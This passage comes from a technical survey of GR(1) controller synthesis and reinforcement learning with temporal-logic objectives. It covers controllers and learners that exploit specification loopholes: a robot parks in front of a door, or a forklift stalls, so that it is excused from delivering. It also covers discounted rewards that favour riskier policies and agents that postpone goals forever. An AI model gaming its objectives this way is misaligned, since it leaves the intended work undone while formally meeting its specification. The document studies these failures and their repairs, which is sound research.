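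The real forklift robot sometimes stopped and never moved again. To find out why, Maoz and Ringert had the synthesis tool label each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it. The possible reasons were that the transition satisfied a justice constraint, worked towards one, or prevented the environment from satisfying one of its own.

The labels showed that the forklift drove forward on a station and, if it was still on the station one step later, stopped for good. Because the forklift was no longer moving, the sensor had to keep reporting "station", so the forklift could never "eventually leave". The environment could not satisfy both assumptions, so the forklift no longer had to deliver cargo.

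Maoz and Ringert fixed this by rewriting the second assumption. Other assumptions in their final specification have explicit exceptions for the robot's own behaviour. For example, a loaded forklift that drives forward will eventually find a station *unless it stops or reverses*. They could trace the fault by hand because the faulty controller had only 80 states, but the controllers towards the end of the project were too large for that.

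Two other failures in the same project show that a robot can stand still without having forced a violation. In one, the specification assumed that turning would eventually clear the distance sensor. When the forklift met an obstacle, it turned once, stopped and waited for the obstacle to go away. The specification's assumption allowed the obstacle to move, so the controller was relying on a false assumption rather than forcing a violation. In the other, the station sensor briefly reported a station that wasn't there. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the reading changed while it stood still. This accidental violation sent the forklift into an endless loop of stopping.

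### Testing whether a violation can be forced

Klein and Pnueli (2010) called an environment *well-separated* if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. An engineer can test for this with an ordinary GR(1) solver. Conner and colleagues describe the procedure, which they took from earlier work by Maoz and Ringert:

1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Replace the system's initial and safety guarantees with "true", so that the system may do anything.
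3. Replace its justice guarantees with "false", so that it must achieve the impossible infinitely often.
4. Solve the new game. The system can win only by making an assumption false, so if it wins from any state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

For the coffee robot, step 3 turns the formula into G F open → G F false, which is equivalent to ¬G F open. The robot can guarantee this by parking in front of the door, so the specification fails the test. The vacuity test uses a similar replacement, but it examines what a given system does, not whether any strategy could force the violation.

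An exception in the assumption repairs the coffee specification:

G F(open ∨ blocking) → G F delivered.

If the robot parks in front of the door, the assumption is now true and the robot must still make its deliveries. If it keeps clear, the environment can satisfy the assumption by opening the door. The robot can therefore no longer make the assumption false, and the sensible strategy of waiting in the bay still works.

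Maoz and Ringert applied their method to 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016) and concluded that a lack of well-separation is a common problem. The tools for the specification language described in *Spectra* (2019) include the well-separation test. They can also compute a strategy that forces the environment to violate its assumptions and highlight a minimal set of assumptions responsible, so the engineer doesn't have to trace the problem by hand, as was necessary with the forklift.

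### How a fix for retries created a trap

Conner and colleagues synthesized robot supervisors, programs that decide which of a robot's skills to run next. Their four domains were a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated household robot that brings butter and bread to a dining table, and a quadcopter. Skills such as moving can fail, and if the environment makes every attempt fail, most tasks are impossible. The specification therefore needs an assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

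One way to write the assumption for moving is G F(move → X moved). It holds if, infinitely often, either the robot is not trying to move or its attempt succeeds. But the household robot has to log each failure before it tries again, and it is not trying to move while it logs. The implication is vacuously true at every logging step, so the environment can make every move fail without breaking the assumption. The specification was unrealizable, and the river-crossing puzzle had the same problem.

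The obvious repair is a "pending" flag that is set when the robot first tries to move and stays set until a move succeeds. The assumption becomes G F(pending → X moved). This closes the environment's loophole, because logging steps no longer satisfy the assumption, but it opens one for the robot. If the robot stops trying after one failure, no move can succeed and the flag stays set forever. The assumption is then false, and the robot is excused from its task.

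The synthesis tool exploited this loophole. In all 44 trials of the basic household task with the pending flag, it produced a controller that formally won the game but could enter a loop that prevented it from ever finishing the task. In one such loop, the robot kept trying to put an item down and never tried to move again. The trials covered two encodings of the specification and 22 orderings of its variables, so they show that the fault persists across those choices, not across 44 different tasks. Conner and colleagues also found the fault in a version of the household task with closed containers and in the quadcopter specification under both encodings.

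An audit found these loops by searching the finished controller for regions with no path to the goal, and it blocked the faulty controllers before any robot ran them. Other measurements did little to reveal the problem. In the basic household task, peak memory use was within 6% of that for the recommended formulation without the flag, and solving took 1.4 to 2.0 times as long.

Conner and colleagues added a guarantee to the coffee and household specifications that tells the robot to keep retrying. Both controllers kept exactly the same transitions, including the household robot's trap. The new guarantee is a justice guarantee, so when a justice assumption is broken, the robot no longer has to satisfy it, just as it no longer has to finish the task.

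The formulation they recommend requires that the robot infinitely often either reaches its goal or has an attempt fail. It does not assume that attempts will succeed, so the robot cannot satisfy the specification by breaking that justice assumption. This version, without the pending flag, was the only one that produced executable controllers under both encodings in all six of their comparisons. Its guarantee is weaker, though. It ensures that the robot reaches its goal only if failures eventually stop, so a robot whose attempts fail forever also satisfies it.

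The well-separation test and the audit sometimes disagreed. With the pending flag, the specifications for the river puzzle and the larger coffee task failed the test, but the audit found no trap in their controllers. In the basic household task, even the recommended specification failed the test because of how the author had written the rules against carrying two items at once. Rewriting those rules to refer to the next step removed the warning and left the controllers unchanged. A failed test is a reason to inspect the controller, not proof that it is faulty. A controller can also pass the audit and still fail, because it may circle forever in a region that has an exit.

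### Controllers that leave the environment a way to comply

Another repair changes the synthesis algorithm instead of the specification. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates the problem with two robots in a six-cell maze. The controlled robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that the other robot visits the remaining two corners infinitely often and therefore keeps clearing the narrow middle passage.

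The desired strategy is to take turns in the passage. Instead, slugs produced a controller that waits until the other robot has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption about its behavior fails. If the other robot does not set off straight away, the controlled robot occupies the passage and stays there, which also makes the assumption fail.

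Majumdar and colleagues also require *non-conflictingness*, which means that after any finite stretch of play, the environment must still be able to satisfy all its justice assumptions. Parking in the corner violates this requirement. The controller must also satisfy the original implication, so if the environment meets its assumptions whenever it can, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

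The additional running time is small in theory. GR(1) algorithms find the winning states with nested loops, each of which grows or shrinks a set of states until it stops changing. The usual algorithm has three levels of nesting and the new one has four. With n states and d levels, the running time grows as n^⌈d/2⌉, where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. The growth is therefore n² for both algorithms, although their running times can differ by a constant factor.

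In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert also synthesize controllers that do not block any assumption, even when they could. They add faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

### What carries over to a learner

All these cases come from synthesis, which solves the game exactly. They prove that the loophole exists in the specifications and that solvers return controllers that use it, but they don't show how often a trained agent would find it. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does train agents on contracts of this form, but its main result is a lower bound on the probability that the whole system satisfies its specification. That bound doesn't establish whether an agent will sabotage an assumption. Any conclusion about learners here is therefore inferred from their incentives.

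Suppose the coffee robot learns in episodes of fixed length, with the formula F open → F delivered and a sparse acceptance reward. If the robot keeps clear of the door, the door opens in 98% of episodes, and the robot then delivers the coffee 90% of the time. The waiting policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.902, while the parked robot satisfies it with probability 1.

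A synthesis tool may return either strategy if both win, but this learner has a reason to prefer parking. Parking is also easier to discover, since the robot only has to reach one cell and stay there. In other tasks, breaking the assumption may take a long and precise sequence of actions that a learner might never try, even though a solver would find it.

When training a learner, the designer can often fix this by leaving out the assumption and rewarding F delivered alone. A synthesis tool needs the assumption because it plans for the worst possible environment, but a learner trains in one particular environment, where the door opens at some actual rate. With this reward, the waiting policy earns 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882 on average and the parked robot earns 0. The waiting policy gets no reward in the 2% of episodes when the door stays shut on its own, but that gives the robot no reason to block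 the door.

If the assumption must stay in the formula, an engineer can measure the share of successful runs in which it fails. This is a vacuity score with the guarantee replaced by "false". The share is 0.02/0.902, or about 2%, for the waiting robot and 100% for the parked robot. The engineer also needs to compare these figures with the share for a robot that keeps clear of the door, because some environments break their assumptions even when the robot does not interfere.

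Non-conflictingness is harder to transfer. Majumdar and colleagues point out that it depends on which continuations remain possible, so it is not a property of individual traces. A designer therefore can't add it to the reward as one more clause of the formula. With a model of the environment, the designer could identify the situations from which the assumption can no longer come true and remove the actions that lead there. Even this may be too weak in a short episode. If a robot blocks the door until two steps before the end, the environment can still comply, but the door will probably stay shut.

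## When the discounted return favours a policy that satisfies the formula less often

The loopholes so far were intent gaps, but a reward gap can arise even when the formula is exactly right. One common reward gives 1 for every visit to an accepting state and discounts later visits. It can favour a policy that satisfies the formula less often, even when the agent has only one decision to make.

### A gamble that pays better than certainty

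Voloshin and colleagues give an agent a choice between two actions, under a formula that requires infinitely many visits to accepting states. Action A leads into a loop that passes through an accepting state every second step, forever. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Counting from the first possible visit, the expected returns are

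A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

Since 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher return whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 that threshold is about 0.53. If α is 0.8, A returns 5.26 and B returns 8.0, so a learner that maximises its return chooses B and violates the formula in one run out of five, although A never violates it. Choosing at random between the two does not help, because the return of any mixture lies between 5.26 and 8.0.

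Voloshin and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 for every γ, but their formula for the return gives 1/2 only in the limit as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, so at α = 0.6 the learner still correctly chooses A, whose return is 1.33 against 1.2 for B. Raising γ, the usual way to make a learner take more account of the future, therefore makes this gamble more attractive. As γ approaches 1, the choice depends on average reward per step, which is 1/2 for A and α for B.

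The loss can be much larger than one run in five. If A's loop takes k steps instead of two, B has the higher return whenever α exceeds (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵏ), which approaches 1/k as γ approaches 1. For a ten-step loop and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.105, so the learner would choose B even if it failed almost nine times in ten, although A always succeeds.

A penalty of c for every step in the dead end reduces B's return to (α − (1 − α)c)/(1 − γ), but no fixed c makes A the better choice for every α. With γ = 0.9, for A to be better, c must exceed 1.37 when α = 0.8, 46 when α = 0.99 and 472 when α = 0.999. The designer does not know α in advance, and cannot simply choose an enormous penalty, since in the example by Littman and colleagues a larger penalty made the wrong action look better.

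### Rewards read off a Rabin automaton

Hahn and colleagues had already published a version of this gamble in 2018. In their grid world, one action satisfies the formula with certainty, while another leads with probability p to a cell where accepting moves are more frequent. If every accepting move earns the same reward, the policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble whenever p exceeds 1/2.

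Their other counterexample concerns Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 method for deriving rewards from a *Rabin automaton*. Such an automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each consisting of a "bad" set and a "good" set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses bad transitions only finitely often and good transitions infinitely often. The method picks one pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then every reward-maximising policy does too, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

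Hahn and colleagues refuted this with four cells in a square. In each cell the agent can rest, which leaves it where it is, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is

(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b.

The agent must eventually stay in a g₀ cell forever or in a g₁ cell forever, and it must never enter b. The starting cell has one g₀ neighbour and one g₁ neighbour, and the cell diagonally opposite is b. The task is easy because the agent can move once, reach a g₀ or g₁ cell whichever way the move turns out, and rest there forever.

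The automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and the method has to choose between them before training. Suppose it chooses g₀ and p is 1/2. The first move ends in g₀ half the time, and the agent rests there. Otherwise it ends in g₁, where resting contributes nothing towards the chosen pair, so the reward-maximising policy moves again. That move returns the agent to the start with probability 1/2 and puts it in b with probability 1/2. The overall chance of success x therefore satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)x, which gives x = 2/3. Choosing g₁ gives the same result by symmetry. For general p, the two choices succeed with probabilities 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p), both below 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Under either choice, the policy can leave a permanently good cell and risk a violation, because the reward covers only one of the two pairs even though satisfying either would be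 enough.

Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton removes the choice of pair, since a Büchi automaton has only one kind of accepting transition. Hahn and colleagues use a variant that may make a guess about the future, for example that the agent will stay in g₀ from now on, and then behaves deterministically. Their gambling example shows that with this change alone, the reward can still favour frequent visits to accepting transitions over guaranteed ones.

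### Discounting only when a reward arrives

To fix this, Voloshin and colleagues propose *eventual discounting*, which applies the factor γ after each visit to an accepting state and leaves all other steps undiscounted. The first visit is worth 1, the next γ, and the one after that γ², however many steps lie between them. Action A now returns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, and B returns 0.8 × 10 = 8. A has the higher return for every α below 1.

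More generally, a run with n visits to accepting states returns (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Every run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many visits and so returns exactly 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the expected return by 1 − γ therefore gives

satisfaction probability + Pr(the run fails) × (average of 1 − γⁿ over failed runs).

The second term is undeserved credit for visits made before a run failed. Voloshin and colleagues prove that it is at most log(1/γ) × O, where O is the average number of accepting visits in the policy's failed runs. From this they conclude that the satisfaction probability of the return-maximising policy falls short of the best achievable one by at most

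2 log(1/γ) × m,

where m is the largest value of O for any policy. (The factor of 2 is not needed, because the scaled return never falls below the satisfaction probability.)

The credit can be large. Suppose action A is unavailable and the alternative to B is a circuit along a slippery ledge. Each lap counts as one accepting visit and is followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall. A robot that keeps circling will eventually fall, so this policy satisfies the formula with probability 0. Its scaled return is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + 0.001γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 0.91, compared with 0.8 for B, so the learner picks a policy that is certain to fail over one that succeeds in four runs out of five. With γ = 0.999, the circuit's return is only 0.50, and the learner picks B.

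Here m is 1,000, the average number of laps before the fall, so the bound stays above 1 and guarantees nothing until γ exceeds 0.9995. If the fall were a hundred times rarer, γ would have to be a hundred times closer to 1. In a finite environment, m is finite because only finitely many deterministic policies need considering. For infinite families of policies, such as those of a robot with continuous movements, m may be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues point out that computers, having finite precision, can represent only finitely many policies. That makes m finite, but does not make it small enough for the bound to be useful.

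The case for eventual discounting rests on proofs, because the experiments by Voloshin and colleagues do little to test it. They trained agents in four domains, including a Pac-Man game and a simulated car on a circular track, and compared eventual discounting with and without a technique that reuses experience by copying each observed step as if the automaton had been in each of its other states. The technique sped up learning in every domain except the car, but none of the comparisons included ordinary discounting. They also had no practical way to compute satisfaction probabilities for the continuous tasks, so they judged those policies visually.

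### A small chance of ending the run

In a different repair from 2018, Hahn and colleagues add a new state t to the product and redirect every accepting transition to it with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The learner's only goal is to reach t. A run with n accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζⁿ, so a run that would have had infinitely many reaches it almost surely, while a run with only finitely many may never reach it. In the two-action example, A reaches t with probability 1 and B with probability α.

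With ζ = 0.9999, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it ends in t, so the learner waits a long time for its reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition as it happens, while keeping the chance of ending the run. They prove that the probability of reaching t is 1 − ζ times the expected total of these rewards, so both versions rank policies identically. They also show that one can instead drop the random ending and weight the rewards 1, ζ, ζ², …, a rule they sum up as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". This is eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues named three years later, except that it attaches rewards to transitions instead of states. The ledge circuit therefore exposes the same loophole in all of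 these rewards.

The 2018 proof shows that ζ is close enough to 1 whenever (1 − ζ)f < δ. Here δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best, and f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its permanent behaviour. In the choice between B and the ledge, f is 1,000 and δ is 0.8, so any ζ above 0.9992 is safe, though the actual threshold is about 0.996. Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner isn't given.

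However, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimal policy, because only such a policy can reach t with certainty.

Even then, a learner may not be able to tell the policies apart. Hahn and colleagues built a model called "deferred", in which one action leads through a chain full of accepting transitions to a region with none, and the other leads through a chain without accepting transitions to a region where they recur forever. Only the second action satisfies the formula. But if the first chain has, say, 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, the first action reaches t with probability 1 − 0.5²⁰, or 0.999999, and no realistic amount of sampling would distinguish that from 1. For small ζ, Q-learning with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps gave both actions the same value, so the policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula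 half the time. As ζ increased, this figure jumped from 0.5 to 1, and by ζ = 0.9999 the learner had correctly estimated the first action's value as 0. The reward had the right optimum throughout, so the failure was in the learning, and a larger ζ fixed it.

A model checker confirmed that Q-learning with this reward found the highest achievable satisfaction probability on 21 small models, including both counterexamples. The largest had 122 states. These are good results for the reduction, but on models this small an engineer can raise ζ and check the outcome. In a system too large for a model checker, nobody would notice that ζ was too low.

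### Two discount factors

In Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, every step carries a discount, but steps outside accepting states carry much less of it. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. All other states pay nothing and discount by γ. As both factors approach 1, γ has to get there faster, so that

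(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

Under this condition, the value of every policy converges to its probability of satisfying the formula. The condition keeps the discounting between visits small compared with the discount applied at a visit. If the two discount factors were equal, this would be ordinary discounting, and the gamble would again have the higher return.

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. In the two-action example, these values make action A worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99999), or 0.999, and B worth α, so the learner prefers B only if it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. But A's value falls as its loop gets longer. If A visits an accepting state only once every 1,000 steps, it is worth about 0.504, and the learner can again prefer B even when B fails almost half the time. A robot on a long patrol can easily take 1,000 steps per round. The theorem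 guarantees only that the optimal policy is right when γ is above some threshold, which depends on the environment.

The table compares the rewards on the original two-step loop, with α = 0.8. The discount factor or ζ is 0.9 except in the last row, which uses Bozkurt and colleagues' values.

| Reward | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 5.26 | 8.0 | B |
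| Average number of accepting visits per step | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Eventual discounting | 10 | 8 | A |
| Probability of reaching t | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Two discount factors | 0.999 | 0.8 | A |

In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' tests, a robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering a forbidden one. Each move went sideways with probability 0.2. From one corner, the shortest route to safety had a 0.2 probability of entering a forbidden cell, while a longer route avoided it almost surely. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took the longer route. This shows that the method can find the safer route, but the test did not include an agent with ordinary discounting, so it does not show that the usual reward would have missed it.

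Setting γ to 1 would turn this scheme into eventual discounting and remove the problem with long loops. Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1 because Q-learning can otherwise settle on wrong values. In a corridor where the robot can pace forever without reaching anything, the undiscounted update sets the value of each cell to the value of the best next cell. If every estimate starts at 1, the estimates already satisfy the update and never fall to the true value of 0. With a discount at each step, the update has only one solution, and the estimates shrink towards it. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to hurry, because delay then lowers the return.

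### What no discounted reward can do

All these repairs have a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on probabilities that the learner does not know. The theorem by Alur and colleagues about "eventually b" shows that some such dependence is unavoidable for discounted rewards in a fixed environment. Their proof uses a state with two actions. The direct action reaches the goal b with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The other action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability q at each step.

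1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. The direct action always reaches the goal and the waiting room never leads anywhere. Any acceptable reward must therefore give the direct action a higher return, by some margin.
2. Now lower p slightly, say to 0.95, and raise q slightly above 0. The agent always leaves the waiting room eventually, so waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the direct action with probability only 0.95.
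3. If q is small enough, the agent almost certainly stays in the waiting room for so long that discounting makes everything after it negligible. Up to that point, the run is identical to the hopeless run in step 1, and any reward that depends on the history must treat it identically. The direct action keeps most of its margin and still has the higher return, although it is now the wrong choice.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 on reaching the goal, γ is 0.9 and q is 0.001. The direct action returns 0.95 and waiting returns about 0.009. With γ = 0.99999, waiting returns 0.990, so the agent correctly prefers it. But if q were one in ten million, waiting would return only about 0.01 even with this γ. Rewarding the agent for waiting does not solve the problem, because it would get the same reward if the door never opened.

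Formally, the theorem is that the states, actions, starting state and labelling can be fixed so that, for every discounted reward machine, some transition probabilities make a return-maximising policy suboptimal for the formula. The proof doesn't require the reward machine to have finitely many states, so the result extends to any bounded reward that depends on the history. With a small change, the proof also covers "always b".

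The theorem does not rule out a reward that suits one environment whose probabilities are known, which is why γ = 0.99999 could work above. It also assumes that the environment is not modified, so it does not apply to constructions that add a new state and redirect transitions to it, as Hahn and colleagues do. Alur and colleagues show that state-dependent discounts, like Bozkurt and colleagues', are equivalent to a single discount plus a chance of moving to a new state where the rewards stop. For both constructions, a suitable parameter exists for each environment and formula. In 2021 Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether there is such a construction for all of LTL that does not depend on the transition probabilities.

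Learners usually find only nearly optimal policies, and Alur and colleagues prove a further theorem about these in the same work. No construction of the kind above, which simulates at most one real step at a time, can turn "always b" into a discounted reward and also guarantee that a nearly maximal return means a nearly maximal satisfaction probability. A tiny change in the environment can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0 while barely changing the discounted return. This insensitivity makes discounted rewards easy to learn from but is incompatible with the guarantee. For example, a robot that patrols a ledge forever and never slips satisfies "never fall" with probability 1. If it slips on average once in a million steps, the probability is 0, but with a reward of 1 per step until the fall and γ = 0.99, the return drops only from 100 to 99.99.

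### Average reward instead of discounting

The theorem about the fork does not cover rewards averaged over an infinite run, and such averages work as an objective for "eventually b". Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives reward 0 until b becomes true and 1 at every step from then on. The average over the whole run is 1 if the agent ever makes b true, however late, and 0 otherwise. The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. At the fork, the expected average is 1 for waiting and 0.95 for the direct action. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives a machine for safety formulas.

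For "b infinitely often", the table shows that rewarding each accepting visit fails under average reward, and Alur and colleagues prove that every other reward machine that reads only labels also fails in some environment. To work, the machine must give a higher average reward to a run in which b is always true than to one in which it is always false. A run in which b keeps recurring, but only for one step between very long stretches without it, satisfies the formula. Yet lengthening those stretches brings its average reward as close as one likes to that of a suitable run without any b. A gamble that, with probability just below 1, makes b true at every step then has a higher average reward than a policy that is certain to make b true infinitely often but does so rarely.

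This result applies only to a single machine that has to work in every environment. Alur and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a different machine for each set of states, actions and labels could succeed. In the two-action example, a machine designed for that environment can succeed. If the designer knows that both loops keep returning to an accepting state, the machine can give a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in either loop, however often the accepting visits come. A then averages 1 and B averages α, for any value of α. The designer needs to know the shape of the environment but none of its probabilities. The machine would need further safeguards if the agent could stay in a loop without making the accepting visits.

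*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) describes a 2024 algorithm by Le and colleagues that uses average reward for all of LTL. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, reduces the formula to an average-reward objective and converges to an optimal policy in the limit. It is compatible with both of Alur and colleagues' negative results about reward machines. The fork argument depends on discounting, which the algorithm does not use. The argument about rare visits rules out only a single label-reading machine for all environments, and an algorithm that builds a model of its environment can take that environment into account. Chang and Bansal summarise the fork theorem as showing that no optimality-preserving reduction from reachability to discounted rewards exists, but this omits the condition that the environment stays fixed and the reward is chosen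 before the probabilities.

Convergence in the limit is a weak guarantee because it does not bound how much experience the learner needs. Average rewards are also as sensitive to small errors as the formula is, as any objective that always agrees with the formula must be. The patrolling robot that never slips averages 1 and the one that slips once in a million steps averages 0, so a learner whose model is off by one in a million may choose the wrong policy.

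Learning a model also requires many estimates. For the coffee robot's 324 product states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 324 × 324 × 4 = 419,904 entries, while Q-learning needs 1,296 estimates. Chang and Bansal therefore return to Q-learning, but without the discount. Their algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value of target states at 1 and of dead ends at 0, and starts every other estimate at 0. The estimates converge to the true probabilities of reaching the target, and no parameter has to be close enough to 1. On a standard set of verification benchmarks, a version that replays each episode backwards reached the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method.

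The proof replaces the discount with the expected time until a run ends, so it assumes that there is no region, like the corridor above, where the agent could stay forever without reaching a target or a dead end. Most robots can stand still, so this assumption rarely holds unless such regions are removed. Chang and Bansal point out that a standard construction does this by merging each region into a single state. But finding the regions requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment would have to discover that first.

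## Putting off an "eventually" goal forever

Learning without a discount closes one reward gap, but it also removes the agent's incentive to act sooner. A robot given the formula F office ("eventually reach the office") can then postpone the trip at every step and never go.

No finite test can catch this failure, because however long the robot has stood still, it may still reach the office on the next step and satisfy F office.

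Two different faults look identical in such a test. A robot that reaches the office after a year satisfies F office with probability 1, but if its owner wanted coffee this morning, there is an intent gap. A robot that never sets off satisfies the formula with probability 0, which is a learning gap if the reward agrees with the formula.

An engineer can distinguish a robot that will leave later from one that never will by inspecting the policy instead of the trace. If the learned policy always picks the same action in a given product state, and standing still leaves that state unchanged, the robot will either leave at once or stand still forever.

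### Why waiting looks as good as going

The smallest example has one state, two actions and no discounting. "Go" reaches the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. "Wait" gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state.

Let V be the value of the state, meaning the highest expected return from there. Going is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the state will be worth one step later, which is V again. The *Bellman equation*, which equates the value of a state with the value of its best action, is therefore

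V = max(V, 1).

The true value, 1, solves the equation, but so does every larger number. Suppose the agent's estimate starts at 2. Waiting then seems to be worth 2 and going only 1, so the agent waits. It receives no reward and ends up in a state with an estimated value of 2, so it has no reason to revise the estimate.

A satisfaction probability cannot exceed 1, so a designer could cap all estimates at 1. That leaves V = 1 as the only solution, but at V = 1 the two actions tie. Waiting once doesn't lower the probability, since the agent can still choose "go" on the next step. Only waiting every time is a mistake, and the equation can't rule that out because it compares one action at a time.

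Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, analyses two standard planning algorithms on the same example, with costs in place of rewards. Value iteration repeatedly replaces V with max(V, 1), so it finds the right value if V starts at or below 1, but V never changes if it starts above 1. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to whichever action then looks best. If the current policy is "go", the value is 1, the actions tie, and the algorithm may switch to "wait". The value of always waiting is 0, so it switches back to "go", and it can repeat this cycle forever.

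Breaking ties in favour of "go" would solve this example, but Bertsekas notes that the right tie-break is not clear in general. The same tie appears when going is penalised and waiting is not, and in that case waiting is correct.

Choosing at random between tied actions at every step works better. In the example, the agent leaves after two steps on average. But in a corridor of 100 cells where "forward" and "back" tie everywhere, a random walk from the far end takes about 10,000 steps. The method also needs exact ties, which are rare among learned estimates.

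Suppose that "go" succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise locks the agent out for good. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt moves the estimate for "go" a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0, so it keeps fluctuating around 0.9. Each wait moves the estimate for "wait" towards the larger of the two estimates, so the "wait" estimate can rise but never fall. If "go" is at 0.95 after a run of successes and "wait" is at 0.92, one failure lowers "go" to 0.855, leaving "wait" with the higher estimate. Later successes can raise "go" above 0.92 again, but further waits then raise "wait" too. With enough exploration, "wait" ends up near the top of the range in which "go" fluctuates, and the greedy choice is then almost always to wait.

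With any discount factor γ below 1, the equation V = max(γV, 1) has only one solution, V = 1, and waiting is then worth γ. But the last section's repairs need γ very close to 1, which makes an overestimate fade slowly. With γ = 0.99999 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for "wait" takes about 54,000 more waits to fall from 0.95 to 0.90.

### The same ambiguity in published methods

Several published rewards for LTL, including eventual discounting, do not discount between accepting visits. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that these methods have the same problem. They name four earlier works that allow a discount factor of 1 outside accepting states, including one by Voloshin and colleagues.

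Their example has three states. From the start, action α leads to an accepting state where the agent stays forever, and action β leads to a non-accepting state where it also stays forever. With γ_B as the discount at accepting states, the equations for the two final states are

V(accepting) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B V(accepting)

V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting).

The only solution to the first equation is 1, but any number solves the second. If the learner's estimate for the non-accepting state happens to be 2, the learner picks β and never satisfies the formula.

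Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the correct solution to the equations is the only one if the learner sets the value to 0 in every *rejecting* region. A rejecting region is a set of non-accepting states that the policy never leaves after entering. Their evidence is this proof and the three-state example rather than training runs, so it does not show how often a learner reaches a wrong solution.

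The condition is also difficult to apply because the rejecting regions depend on the policy. In the wait/go example, the only state is a rejecting region under "wait" but leads to the goal under "go". A learner therefore cannot set the value permanently while its policy is still changing. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), a follow-up, notes that the condition may fail during policy updates.

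Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, propose a fix for formulas such as F office, which a finite trace can satisfy. Their method first learns with a discount, but only to identify a set of states whose values it should hold constant. Holding them constant removes the ambiguity, so the method then drops the discount and alternates between evaluating and improving the policy. Xuan and Wang prove that this process ends at an optimal policy and test it on a grid world with random moves.

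With a full model of the environment, the tie between waiting and making progress is easy to break. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a strategy that uses only actions that preserve the best achievable satisfaction probability and leave a positive chance of making an accepting transition. Waiting forever fails the second requirement. A learner without a model has to discover which actions make progress.

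### Choosing when to commit

For some formulas, the agent can also postpone a step that exists only in the automaton. Take F G charger, which requires the robot to reach its charger eventually and then stay there forever. No finite trace reveals whether the robot's current stay is the final one, so the usual automaton leaves that judgement to the agent. As Voloshin and colleagues describe it, the automaton has three states:

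- "Searching" is the initial state, and the robot may be anywhere.
- "Committed" is the accepting state, and the robot must be on the charger at every step.
- "Failed" is permanent, and the automaton enters it if the robot leaves the charger after committing.

A *jump* takes the automaton from "searching" to "committed". In *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022), the learner has jumps available as extra actions. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) describes the jump as the agent's "guess".

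Without a discount, a robot on a reliable charger faces the wait/go equation again. Jumping is worth 1, and staying in "searching" is worth V, because the robot can always jump later. Until it jumps, nothing it does counts against it, so it can roam the building forever with a commitment always one step away. (If it happens to sit on the charger forever without jumping, its trace does satisfy the formula, yet it never earns a reward.)

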